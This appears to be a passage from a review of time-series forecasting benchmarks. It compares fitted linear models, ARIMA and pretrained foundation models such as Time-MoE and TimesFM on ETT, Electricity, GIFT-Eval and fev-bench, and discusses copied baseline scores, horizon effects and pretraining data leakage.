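| Dataset, horizon 96 | Closed-form linear, window 720 | Time-MoE, zero-shot | Time-MoE, fine-tuned |
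|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.323 |
| ETTh2 | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.274 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | 0.281 | 0.256 |
| ETTm2 | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.183 |
| Weather | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.154 |

With a 336-step window, DLinear had a higher error than Time-MoE on Weather at this horizon, 0.176 against 0.157. The longer window puts the linear model ahead by 10%, and Time-MoE still trails after fine-tuning. On ETTh1 and ETTm1, Time-MoE leads by 7 to 8% zero-shot and 14 to 17% fine-tuned. The ridge search of Huang and colleagues lowered the linear errors on those two datasets only to 0.369 and 0.297. They argue that tuning the preprocessing closes most of the gap to larger models with far less computation. That holds on Weather, ETTh2 and ETTm2, but not on ETTh1 and ETTm1, which seem to contain something that a fixed matrix cannot use.

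### Errors that grow with the horizon

Averaged over the five datasets, Time-MoE's results worsen relative to NLinear's as the horizon grows.

| Horizon | NLinear, fitted | Time-MoE, zero-shot | Time-MoE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.238 |
| 192 | 0.309 | 0.298 | 0.279 |
| 336 | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| 720 | 0.395 | 0.439 | 0.413 |

Zero-shot Time-MoE is 2% ahead of NLinear at 96 steps and 11% behind at 720. Over the same range, the fine-tuned model goes from 9% ahead to 5% behind. NLinear forecasts the whole horizon directly, whereas Time-MoE needs thirteen rounds of prediction to reach step 720, so its errors can accumulate.

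An experiment by Shi and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed output layers from the smallest version and measured the average error at 96 steps. The number of rounds in the table follows from the lengths of the remaining layers.

| Output layers (steps) | Rounds for 96 steps | Average MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 32, 64 | 2 | 0.262 |
| 1, 8, 32 | 3 | 0.273 |
| 1, 8 | 12 | 0.320 |
| 1 | 96 | 1.382 |

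Forecasting one step at a time gives a larger error than always predicting the series average, which scores about 1. The error rises with every increase in the number of rounds. However, the experiment stops at 96 steps and also changes what the model learns in training, so it does not show how much of the loss at 720 steps comes from iteration.

On Global Temp, by contrast, zero-shot Time-MoE beat DLinear, with an average error of 0.253 against 0.288. Shi and colleagues fitted DLinear to the dataset themselves, and its average error was the lowest of their eight fitted rivals. The gap was widest at 720 steps, where Time-MoE scored 0.288 and DLinear 0.380, although Time-MoE again needs thirteen rounds to forecast that far. Weather and climate archives make up 90% of Time-MoE's training collection, so Global Temp resembles the training data far more than the readings of an electricity transformer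 do. DLinear's error may also be too high. If Shi and colleagues gave it the 96-step window behind their other linear scores, its input covered four days of hourly temperatures, while Time-MoE's covered up to 128 days.

### The DLinear column in Time-MoE's own table

The Time-MoE paper compares the fine-tuned models with fitted ones, including DLinear, and reports an average MSE reduction of 24% for the fine-tuned models. However, Shi and colleagues copied the fitted models' scores, except those on Global Temp, from the iTransformer paper, where every model had a 96-step window. The copied DLinear errors are far above those that Zeng and colleagues obtained with a 336-step window. The table shows results for the 192-step horizon.

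| Dataset, horizon 192 | DLinear, window 96 (Time-MoE's table) | DLinear, window 336 | NLinear, window 336 | Time-MoE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.437 | 0.405 | 0.408 | 0.359 |
| ETTh2 | 0.477 | 0.383 | 0.344 | 0.330 |
| ETTm1 | 0.380 | 0.335 | 0.349 | 0.281 |
| ETTm2 | 0.284 | 0.224 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Weather | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

On ETTm2, fine-tuned Time-MoE is 21% better than the copied DLinear score, equal to DLinear on a longer window, and 1% worse than NLinear. But on ETTh1, Time-MoE still leads by 11% after the correction.

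Over all five datasets and the three horizons from 192 steps up, the same calculation gives an average of 0.445 for the copied DLinear scores and 0.338 for fine-tuned Time-MoE, a reduction of 24%. The reduction falls to 9% against DLinear with a window of 336 steps, which averages 0.373, and to 3% against NLinear, which averages 0.348. Most of Time-MoE's apparent advantage over linear models at these horizons thus comes from limiting the linear model to four days of hourly data and from leaving out NLinear, the variant that copes best with shifts in level.

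The copied scores were still in use in January 2026, when the vLinear paper by Yue and colleagues listed DLinear errors on ETTm1 of 0.380 at 192 steps and 0.413 at 336, the same as in Time-MoE's table. Zeng and colleagues had reported 0.335 and 0.369 for those horizons in 2022.

### Large and small Transformers in one test

Scores from different papers are hard to compare reliably, so *FoundTS* (2024) proposed a common benchmark. It covers forecasters pretrained on time series and those built on language models, and tests each with none, a little, or all of the target dataset's training data.

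In *Scaling Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chakraborty, Delibasoglu and Heintz (2025) tested whether large pretrained models outperform small Transformers trained on one dataset. They gave every model a window of 672 steps. They report one group of results for large architectures trained from scratch and another for the same or similar architectures after pretraining and fine-tuning, and conclude that the pretrained models are significantly better. The test has no linear model, so the last column below adds the better of NLinear and DLinear from Zeng and colleagues, with 336 steps of history. Timer is a pretrained forecaster from 2024, and LLM4TS adapts the language model GPT-2 to forecasting.

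| Dataset | PatchTST | Timer, from scratch | Timer, pretrained and fine-tuned | LLM4TS, fine-tuned | Better linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.457 | 0.393 | 0.510 | 0.404 | 0.413 |
| ETTh2 | 0.393 | 0.379 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.343 |
| ETTm1 | 0.365 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.343 | 0.357 |
| ETTm2 | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.285 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Weather | 0.257 | 0.232 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.246 |
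| Electricity | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.393 | 0.454 | 0.381 | 0.415 | 0.297 |

The figures support the conclusion less well than the paper suggests. The best fine-tuned model, LLM4TS, was pretrained on text, so its success can't show whether pretraining on time series helps. Timer is a direct test of that, and pretraining made it worse on five of the seven datasets. On ETTh1 its error rose from 0.393 to 0.510. With half of the target's training data, where pretraining should help most, the error rose to 0.712. The error of Timer-XL, a successor built for longer histories, rose from 0.410 to 0.516 on the same dataset.

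The pretraining data may be the reason. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a collection of weather records from 4,920 stations over 40 years, which is large but covers only weather. A model pretrained only on weather may start further from the right weights for data from electricity transformers than a randomly initialized model.

The small Transformers also did worse than usual. PatchTST's average on ETTh1 here is 0.457, while its original paper reports 0.413 with a window of 512. Using the original score, LLM4TS's lead over PatchTST shrinks from 12% to 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues restate their findings as five theorems, but these summarise the tables and have no proofs, so they add no evidence beyond the experiments.

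LLM4TS leads the linear models by 2 to 5% on the ETT sets and Weather, but is 2% behind on Electricity and 40% behind on Exchange-Rate. Since it had twice as much history as the linear models, its leads are too small to show that it is the better forecaster. The large models look better at short horizons. Chakraborty and colleagues gave Timer-XL and iTransformer the same window of 96 steps on three datasets of Californian road sensors. At horizons of 12, 24 and 48 steps, Timer-XL's error was 4 to 17% lower in all nine settings.

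### Pretraining a linear model

If pretraining helps because it exposes a model to many kinds of series, it might help a linear forecaster too. Two proposals from 2025 try this in different ways.

*Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describes a model called PCA+Linear. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few basic shapes whose mixtures reproduce most of the variation among windows, such as a level, a slope and a daily wave. The model describes each window by how much of every shape it contains, and a linear layer, fitted to the target dataset, turns these amounts into a forecast. With $P$ for the matrix that extracts the shapes and $H$ for the fitted layer, the forecast is

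$$\hat{x} = H P x$$

up to constants. This is again a single matrix times the window. The difference from DLinear is that $P$ is the same for every dataset, which leaves fewer weights to fit. With a window of 512 steps, 64 shapes and a horizon of 96, $H$ has 6,144 weights, and an unrestricted matrix has 49,152.

The paper reports results competitive with those of leading pretrained forecasters and uses them to question the need for zero-shot forecasting. PCA+Linear can't replace zero-shot forecasting when the target has no training data, because $H$ has to be obtained from such data. When the data exist, though, the result suggests that a pretrained Transformer may owe much of its accuracy to features simple enough for PCA to find. Two other findings are consistent with the rest of the evidence. In tests on unfamiliar data, both the final linear layer and the attention of the pretrained Transformers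 mattered. Varied pretraining data also worked better than large amounts from a few sources, which may explain Timer's results after it was trained on weather data.

Nochumsohn, Marshanski and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear*, built a pretrained forecaster out of linear models that needs no fitting at all. It has 2.5 million parameters, enough for about fifty matrices that each map 512 past values to 96 future ones. Most of these matrices specialise in one cycle length. A router computes the spectrum of the window, which shows how much of its variation falls on each cycle length, and multiplies it by a matrix to score the experts. The forecast is a weighted average over the best-scoring experts:

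$$\hat{x} = \sum_i G_i(x)\,F_i(x)$$

Here $F_i$ is a linear forecaster with normalisation, as in RLinear, and $G_i(x)$ is its share of the combined forecast. Two further experts need no training. One repeats the last value, and the other repeats the window's mean. For a window from Electricity, the router mostly selects the expert for 24-step cycles, which last one day. On Weather, which has ten-minute readings, it mostly selects the expert for 144-step cycles, also one day long, and often adds the last-value expert.

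Super-Linear is not strictly linear, because the shares depend on the window. It can give a daily series and a weekly series different weights, which a single shared matrix cannot do. A large pretrained model might outperform linear models in the same way, but Nochumsohn and colleagues built the procedure into Super-Linear by hand.

Training has two stages. First, each cycle expert trains alone on series stretched or compressed to its cycle length. Then the router and a few general experts train while the cycle experts stay fixed. Without the stretching and compressing, the average error at 96 steps rose from 0.265 to 0.423. It rose only to 0.282 when everything trained in one stage, and to 0.268 without the general experts. The variety of cycles in the data therefore mattered far more than the details of the architecture.

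The next table gives zero-shot averages over the four horizons, alongside the better of Zeng and colleagues' fitted linear models. The Time-MoE results are for its largest version, which Nochumsohn and colleagues did not test. Moirai has 91 million parameters, Timer-XL 84 million and Chronos 201 million.

| Dataset | Better linear model, fitted | Super-Linear | Timer-XL | Time-MoE | Moirai | Chronos |
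|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.404 | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.591 |
| ETTh2 | 0.343 | 0.339 | 0.347 | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.406 |
| ETTm1 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.373 | 0.356 | 0.407 | 0.646 |
| ETTm2 | 0.258 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
| Weather | 0.246 | 0.240 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.288 | 0.292 |
| Electricity | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.174 | – | 0.188 | 0.214 |
| Traffic | 0.433 | 0.461 | – | – | – | 0.614 |

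Nochumsohn and colleagues report that Super-Linear's error is 6.3% lower than that of the smallest Time-MoE and 7.1% lower than that of the middle one. Its margin over the largest version is 3% across the five shared datasets. The largest Time-MoE is clearly better on ETTm1, but Super-Linear is ahead on the other four with about a thousandth of the parameters. Super-Linear used 512 steps of history at every horizon, while Time-MoE had up to 3,072. For a batch of 64 forecasts, Super-Linear needed 0.0018 seconds and the smallest Time-MoE needed 0.69 seconds, partly because Time-MoE handles every value as a separate token.

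Super-Linear is ahead of the fitted linear models on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Weather and behind them on the other four datasets. Like Time-MoE, it is weak at long horizons, since it forecasts 96 steps at a time and needs eight rounds to reach 720. Its error on Traffic jumps from 0.449 at 336 steps to 0.551 at 720, where NLinear has 0.464. The Electricity and Traffic rows need some caution because Super-Linear trained partly on the Monash archive, a public collection that also contains electricity and traffic series.

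Fitting Super-Linear to the target dataset reduced its error only on some datasets. Its average error fell from 0.382 to 0.354 on ETTm1 and from 0.240 to 0.221 on Weather, stayed at 0.402 on ETTh1, and rose from 0.339 to 0.346 on ETTh2. In the same comparison, Timer-XL, trained on the target dataset with 672 steps of history, had the lowest error on Electricity, at 0.155. The closed-form linear model with 720 steps of history and the fitted Super-Linear both reach 0.162. A modern Transformer thus has a real but small advantage on Electricity, of about 4%.

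Super-Linear's results show that these benchmarks require little more than recognising the dominant cycles and applying suitable weights, but not what happens inside Time-MoE or Timer-XL. Nochumsohn and colleagues expect their model to fail on strongly nonlinear or chaotic series, which the nine datasets hardly test.

### Why newer models compete elsewhere

Makers of recent pretrained forecasters, such as Toto 2.0 and Timer-S1, mostly compare their models on wider benchmark collections, above all GIFT-Eval. The long-horizon benchmarks have become awkward for them, partly because the datasets often appear in pretraining collections. Of the eight pretrained models in the zero-shot table of Nochumsohn and colleagues, only three have scores on all seven datasets. Time-MoE lacks two, and TimesFM lacks three, including Weather, which was in its training data. As pretraining collections take in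 more public series, fewer of the old test sets remain unseen.

The leading models, whether fitted or pretrained, are also within a few per cent of one another on most of these datasets. Brigato and colleagues found that slight changes to the setup can alter the ranking. A developer who has trained a model on a trillion data points therefore has little to gain from a benchmark on which NLinear is 3% behind.

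The benchmarks measure only part of what the new models do. They do not score the distributions that most recent models forecast, and seven of the nine datasets are sampled at fixed intervals of an hour or less. Adding more varied datasets does not solve the problem of weak baselines. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* criticises the newer comparisons for including only simple baselines such as seasonal naive and DLinear, which set a low bar for a pretrained model.

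## Results on wider benchmarks and against ARIMA

The two most widely used collections for comparing pretrained forecasters are GIFT-Eval and fev-bench.

### GIFT-Eval and its score

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) combines 23 datasets with 144,000 series from seven domains, including finance, energy, health care, retail and cloud computing. The sampling intervals range from ten seconds to a year. Each combination of dataset, sampling interval and horizon is one task, for a total of 97. In 55 tasks the horizon is short, between 6 and 60 steps. In 21 it is ten times the short horizon, and in the other 21 it is fifteen times. For hourly data, the three horizons are 48, 480 and 720 steps. The collection includes the ETT, Electricity and Weather data, so it extends the long-horizon benchmarks.

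The last 10% of each series is the test period, and models forecast it in consecutive windows that don't overlap. On each task $k$, the benchmark divides the model's error $e_k$ by the error of the seasonal naive forecast. The current leaderboard combines the 97 ratios in a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{k=1}^{97} \frac{e_k}{e_k^{\text{naive}}}\right)^{1/97}$$

If a model halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1, while the ordinary average is 1.25. The gap can be much larger when a method fails badly. In the 2024 tables, the automatic version of exponential smoothing (AutoETS) has an average CRPS about $10^{23}$ times the baseline's, almost entirely because its forecasts exploded on one hourly energy task. The same failure would multiply a geometric mean by only about 1.8. The 2024 figures are consistent with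 an ordinary average, so they are not comparable with the 2026 leaderboard scores.

### fev-bench and extra input series

fev-bench has 100 tasks, and 42 of them come with covariates, which are extra series that may help to predict the target. Some covariates stop at the present, such as past temperatures. Others extend over the forecast period, such as public holidays and planned promotions. In 35 tasks the model has to forecast several related series.

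The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios to seasonal naive, expressed as a percentage. A skill of 48.7 means that the typical error is 51.3% of the baseline's. The benchmark limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, so one complete failure can raise the mean by at most 5%. If a model's developers declare that they used a task's data in pretraining, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt.

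Meyer and colleagues measured what covariates contribute by running the smaller of their two t0 models with and without them. On the 30 tasks with covariates that extend into the future, skill rose from 36.7 to 43.0. On the 12 tasks with past covariates only, it rose from 32.9 to 35.6. The largest gain was on next-day German electricity prices, where adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand, wind and solar power reduced the model's error by 51%. Shifting those forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, so the model uses their timing and not just their level. But covariates raised the error on 11 of the 30 tasks, by up to 15%, which suggests that the model can't always ignore uninformative inputs.

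DLinear and its relatives use only the past of the target series, so they cannot use a wind forecast. The classical methods can, because ARIMA has a variant with extra inputs and boosted trees accept such inputs as additional columns.

### The standings in late 2026

In September 2026, Google's TimesFM-3 had the best score on both benchmarks among the pretrained models that Meyer and colleagues compared, all of them zero-shot. Lower CRPS and MASE and higher skill indicate better forecasts.

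| Model | Parameters | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 330 million | 0.456 | 0.667 | 48.7 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 385 million | 0.467 | 0.685 | – |
| t0-beta | 256 million | 0.474 | 0.687 | 46.7 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | 2.5 billion | 0.476 | 0.696 | 44.4 |
| TiRex-2 | 82.5 million | 0.478 | 0.697 | 45.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 119 million | 0.485 | 0.698 | 47.3 |
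| Moirai 2.0 | 11.4 million | 0.516 | 0.728 | 39.3 |
| Seasonal naive | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

TiRex-2 has an advantage here because its developers entered a separately trained version for each benchmark. Toto 2.0 does worse on fev-bench partly because of the tasks with covariates, where its skill score is 38.8, compared with 48.2 for TimesFM-3.

Small differences in these scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The smaller t0 model has a CRPS of 0.494, 1.8% worse than Chronos-2's, but it had the lower error on 43% of the 97 tasks. The confidence interval for that share, 33% to 54%, includes 50%, so the tasks do not clearly show which model is better.

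TimesFM-3's CRPS is 54% lower than seasonal naive's, while its MASE is 33% lower. The gap may be larger on CRPS partly because CRPS scores the whole forecast distribution. If errors are normally distributed, a correct distribution has a CRPS 29% below that of a point forecast at its median. Taking 29% off TimesFM-3's relative MASE of 0.667 gives 0.47, close to its actual relative CRPS of 0.456. The extra lead on CRPS is therefore about as large as expected if the baseline were scored almost as a point forecast. This makes MASE the fairer measure for comparing TimesFM-3 with a linear forecaster, which outputs one number per step.

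On 15 October, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) announced a pretrained model in four sizes, from 5 to 209 million parameters. The largest ranks first among zero-shot pretrained models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, and the version with 123 million parameters comes within 0.2% of its score. Mistral attributes part of the gain to the way the model handles the horizon. During training, TimesFM-3 and Toto 2.0 replace the values to be forecast with blanks, so those values are also missing as history for later forecasts. Timestral keeps the full history and adds separate tokens that collect information from it for each forecast. On an ordinary processor with eight threads, the smallest version takes 10 milliseconds to forecast one day from three weeks of quarter-hourly data, and the largest takes 140. The computation needed to run a large model is thus a weaker argument for linear models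 than it was in 2022.

A single score also hides how much the gain over seasonal naive varies between tasks. The following rows come from *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*, a 2026 paper on combining pretrained models, and give the MASE for individual tasks, again relative to the baseline.

| Task | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 | Moirai 2.0 | TiRex-2 | Toto 2.0 (313 million) | Average of the five |
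|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, daily, short | 0.692 | 0.704 | 0.715 | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.683 |
| Electricity, hourly, medium | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.744 |
| Electricity, hourly, long | 0.781 | 0.752 | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.798 | 0.763 |
| Car parts sales, monthly, short | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.729 | 0.696 |
| Data-centre machines, 5 minutes, long | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.934 |

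The best model improves on seasonal naive by only 7.4% on the data-centre machines. Moirai 2.0, the smallest model, is the most accurate on car parts. The average of the five forecasts is more accurate than any single model on the first two tasks, so the models' errors must partly cancel out.

### Fitted and classical models on the same tasks

The 2026 table has no fitted models. Meyer and colleagues write that the pretrained models on the public leaderboards systematically outperform the traditional statistical ones, and that the best now beat models tuned to one dataset. The 2024 experiments of Aksu and colleagues are more useful for a breakdown by horizon. They ran five statistical methods and four families of pretrained models, and tuned eight fitted networks with 15 trials per network and task. The table gives the average CRPS relative to seasonal naive. Theta combines a straight trend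 line with exponential smoothing.

| Model | Short (55 tasks) | Medium (21) | Long (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.778 | 0.863 | 0.843 |
| Theta | 0.956 | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| DLinear, fitted | 0.876 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| PatchTST, fitted | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.437 |
| iTransformer, fitted | 0.728 | 0.529 | 0.455 |
| TimesFM, first version | 0.645 | 0.814 | 0.654 |
| Chronos, largest version tested | 0.586 | 0.751 | 0.621 |
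| Moirai, largest version | 0.602 | 0.625 | 0.539 |

Chronos and Moirai were the best models at short horizons. PatchTST was the best at medium and long horizons, and its long-horizon error was 19% lower than that of the largest Moirai model. Aksu and colleagues attribute the decline of TimesFM and Chronos at longer horizons to iterated forecasting. DLinear came within 8% of TimesFM and Chronos at medium and long horizons, much as the fitted linear models did against Time-MoE on the older benchmarks.

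The results at long horizons may be out of date, because many newer models forecast long horizons in one pass. The smaller t0 model, which forecasts up to 1,024 steps that way, ranks 12th of 17 pretrained models on the short tasks, 9th on the medium ones and 6th on the long ones. This supports the idea that forecasting in one pass helps at long horizons, but the ranking includes only pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether they have overtaken PatchTST where it was strongest.

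DLinear did not rank first or second on any of the 97 tasks. But it is a weak example of linear forecasting, since a well-tuned linear regression later beat both Chronos Base and iTransformer on the same benchmark. DLinear's relative performance also depends on the sampling interval. The next table shows this, again using CRPS relative to seasonal naive.

| Interval (tasks) | AutoARIMA | DLinear | PatchTST | Chronos, largest | Moirai, largest |
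|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly (31) | 0.777 | 0.681 | 0.462 | 0.509 | 0.499 |
| Daily (15) | 0.499 | 0.615 | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.392 |
| Weekly (8) | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.641 |
| Monthly (5) | 0.766 | 1.20 | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.917 |
| Quarterly (1) | 0.823 | 1.11 | 0.835 | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| Yearly (1) | 0.942 | 1.22 | 0.848 | 0.978 | 0.775 |

DLinear beats AutoARIMA on hourly data but does worse than seasonal naive on monthly, quarterly and yearly data. On the monthly tasks, AutoARIMA beats the largest Chronos and Moirai models, and TimesFM is the only pretrained model that beats AutoARIMA, with a score of 0.738.

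AutoARIMA's overall average of 0.811 understates its accuracy. Aksu and colleagues gave each statistical method one day per dataset and substituted the seasonal naive result if it ran out of time. AutoARIMA averages exactly 1.00 at intervals of ten seconds, five minutes and ten minutes, so it presumably never finished there. Without those 24 tasks, its average would be about 0.75, slightly better than DLinear's 0.79 on the same tasks. They also cut the history to the latest 1,000 values, about six weeks of hourly data. Another classical method, Theta, had the lowest error on all six tasks with data every ten seconds, where TimesFM's error was 1.8 times the baseline's.

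Classical methods also did better than some pretrained models on BOOM, a benchmark that Datadog built from its monitoring data. On the *BOOM leaderboard*, AutoARIMA has a slightly better average rank than Time-MoE, although its MASE relative to the naive forecast is slightly worse, at 0.824 against 0.806. Datadog's first Toto model has a MASE of 0.617, and its CRPS is much better than AutoARIMA's, at 0.375 against 0.736. Toto has an advantage on these data because its pretraining included Datadog's telemetry.

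### How much data ARIMA needs to catch up

A company with a new sensor has no history on which to fit a model, but it will have some in a year. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, looked for the point at which fitting a classical method becomes worthwhile. They define the break-even point as the smallest amount of training data $n$ with which a classical method is at least as accurate as the best zero-shot model:

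$$n^* = \min\{n : \text{Error}(\text{classical}, n) \le \text{Error}(\text{pretrained})\}$$

One study used 30 datasets to compare six pretrained models (two versions of Chronos-Bolt, three of Moirai, and Lag-Llama) with seasonal naive, exponential smoothing (ETS), ARIMA and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. It fitted the classical methods on 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the training period.

On 16 of the 30 datasets, no classical method matched the pretrained models with any amount of training data. On six, a classical method was ahead with at most 5% of the data. On the other eight, a classical method first matched the pretrained models with between 20 and 100% of the data. The pretrained models were ahead again on two of those eight when the classical methods had all the data, which made the final count 18 to 12 in favour of the pretrained models.

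All nine long-horizon datasets are among the 30. The next table gives the MASE of the best model of each kind on them, with full training data.

| Dataset | Horizon | Best pretrained, zero-shot | Best classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 24 | 0.293 | 0.403 (ETS) |
| ETTh2 | 24 | 0.640 | 1.028 (XGBoost) |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 0.246 | 0.346 (ARIMA) |
| ETTm2 | 96 | 0.824 | 1.239 (seasonal naive) |
| Electricity | 24 | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) |
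| Traffic | 24 | 0.429 | 0.698 (seasonal naive) |
| ILI | 24 | 1.767 | 2.760 (ETS) |
| Exchange-Rate | 30 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) |
| Weather | 720 | 1.061 | 0.963 (seasonal naive) |

The pretrained models lead on seven of the nine, by 19 to 39%. Results against linear forecasters on the same data are much closer, but the classical methods here were weak. On Electricity and Traffic, ARIMA, ETS and XGBoost were all less accurate than seasonal naive, whereas a fitted linear model is far better than seasonal naive on both datasets, at least at 720 steps. Jerome and Simon fitted ARIMA and ETS on at most the latest 200 values, with seasons of no more than 24 steps. On quarter-hourly data, 24 steps are six hours, so neither method could represent the daily cycle. XGBoost used default settings without tuning and could not extrapolate a trend. The study did not include a linear forecaster.

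Other choices favour the pretrained side. Zero-shot models had the full history before the test period as input, up to their input limits, even where the classical methods trained on only 2% of the data. The comparison also takes the best of six pretrained models on each dataset, whereas a user would have to choose one beforehand. Each result rests on at most five test windows of a single series, so the leads of less than 5% on three of the 16 datasets could easily reverse.

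The six early wins for classical methods were all on smooth, persistent series such as exchange rates and river flow, where simple extrapolation is hard to improve on. Similarly, in the 2022 experiments, repeating the last exchange rate beat every Transformer.

Jerome and Simon tried to predict which of the three groups a dataset belongs to from four of its properties, such as its length and the strength of its season. Their classifier was right 40% of the time, while always guessing "pretrained" would have been right 53% of the time. They suggest starting with a zero-shot model when a dataset has fewer than 700 training values and some seasonality. On the ten datasets that met these conditions, the classical methods either lost or had too few values for a fit when less than 20% of the history was available, but they were ahead on four of the ten with the full history. On a monthly series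 from the M3 forecasting competition, ARIMA reached a MASE of 0.602 with just 49 training values, against 2.061 for the best pretrained model.

Fine-tuning rarely helped. With the full training data, LoRA lowered the error by more than 5% on three datasets and raised it by more than 5% on eleven. The largest increase, 52%, was on a short weekly series. Time-MoE gained much more from fine-tuning on the ETT sets, which have far more data. Jerome and Simon cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues, *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, which found that properly tuned models fitted to the task remain competitive with specialised pretrained ones.

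Results from outside the public benchmarks are scarcer. In an evaluation by the firm Macrocosm, both t0 models had a 38% lower mean absolute error than a baseline that reuses earlier prices, measured on 29 months of hourly Texan electricity prices. Meyer and colleagues call this evaluation independent, although two of their co-authors work at Macrocosm. The baseline is close to a seasonal naive forecast, and good models of any kind normally beat such a baseline by about that much.

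Classical models also have advantages other than accuracy. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, review classical and AI-based forecasting from the viewpoint of econometrics. The standard econometric tool is the vector autoregression, which predicts each of several series from the past of all of them. With $p$ series and $L$ past steps it has $p^2L$ coefficients, so it soon needs more data than economists have. But economists can use it to test whether past interest rates help to predict inflation, or to trace how a shock spreads, and Chen and Wang note that these tests don't carry over directly to many modern forecasters. They still regard the vector autoregression as the natural starting point for small systems and for questions of interpretation.

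### Why the two kinds of benchmark disagree

On the long-horizon benchmarks, a linear forecaster has plenty of data with similar patterns. The Electricity dataset has 8.4 million values, nearly all from series with daily and weekly cycles. In GIFT-Eval, by contrast, 68% of the series are yearly, quarterly or monthly, and the yearly ones have 37 values on average.

A linear forecaster can deal with such series in two ways, and neither works well. The first is to fit separate weights to each series. If a yearly series has 31 values after the last six are held out, a window of 12 years and a horizon of six give only 14 training examples for 12 weights per step. By the $1 + p/n$ rule of thumb, the error nearly doubles, and overlap between the examples makes it worse. The second is to share one matrix across all 22,974 yearly series. This provides enough data, but the same weights must forecast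 both growing and shrinking companies. Aksu and colleagues trained one DLinear per dataset, and its error on the yearly task was 22% higher than the baseline's.

A pretrained model avoids the choice because it has learned from millions of other series and can treat the two companies differently. ARIMA avoids it because it has so few parameters. Estimating three parameters from 31 values multiplies the error by only about 1.1, which is why ARIMA stayed close to the pretrained models of 2024 on monthly and quarterly data. The shortage of data explains the pretrained models' lead over linear forecasters better than their lead over ARIMA.

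The lead over ARIMA was largest on hourly data, where ARIMA had at most 1,000 values and one would expect a fitted linear model to do well. Of the benchmark's 97 tasks, 67 use hourly or finer data, and every task has equal weight however many series it contains, so the many short series cannot account for the whole result. Differences in the quality of the baselines, the scoring of distributions and the variety of the series must also contribute.

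The two kinds of benchmark may not disagree much where they overlap. On hourly Electricity at 720 steps, the five pretrained models in the per-task table have a MASE 0.75 to 0.83 times that of seasonal naive. In the tests of Ait Yahia and colleagues, the unrestricted linear model had an MSE of 0.203 on Electricity at the same horizon, against 0.367 for seasonal naive, which gives an RMSE ratio of 0.74. The comparison is only approximate because the error measures and test windows differ and the baselines may use different cycles, but both kinds of model seem to reduce the baseline's error by about a quarter on this dataset.

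## Tests for benchmark data seen during pretraining

A linear forecaster tested on Electricity has been fitted to earlier readings from the same 321 clients. A pretrained forecaster is supposed to do as well without having seen those clients, but its training data may include their records, because Electricity has been public for years and developers assemble training collections from the same archives that supply the benchmarks. If so, both models have trained on those clients, and the pretrained one may also have trained on the test period.

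### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call leakage direct if the test series itself was in the training data. Their example is a public dataset of Australian electricity demand. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on it, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. A comparison of all four models on this dataset would therefore test Lag-Llama and Timer on a dataset used in their pretraining.

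Indirect leakage occurs when the pretraining data include a related series that covers the test dates. Moirai was tested on Australian demand for April 2015 and pretrained on a public collection of Australian weather records that covers the same month. If a cold spell raised demand that month, Moirai may have been trained on records of the cold spell, though not on the demand itself. Nobody has measured whether this helped Moirai.

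A weaker form of overlap occurs when a model has trained on earlier data from the same source as the test set. A model trained on Danish grid data up to 2023 has seen none of the values for 2026, but it has learned the grid's usual weekday pattern. Linear forecasters fitted to the source always learn such patterns too, so this is hardly an unfair advantage. Still, a score that depends on these patterns is a poor guide to how the model would do on a new source.

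### How few datasets are still unseen

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data behind 22 pretrained models presented at leading machine learning venues up to January 2026. They found 401 datasets, of which only 6%, about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. A test that is fair to all 22 models is limited to those datasets, but a comparison of two models can use many more. Some long-horizon benchmarks have already been used in training, since Lag-Llama and UniTime trained on ETT data.

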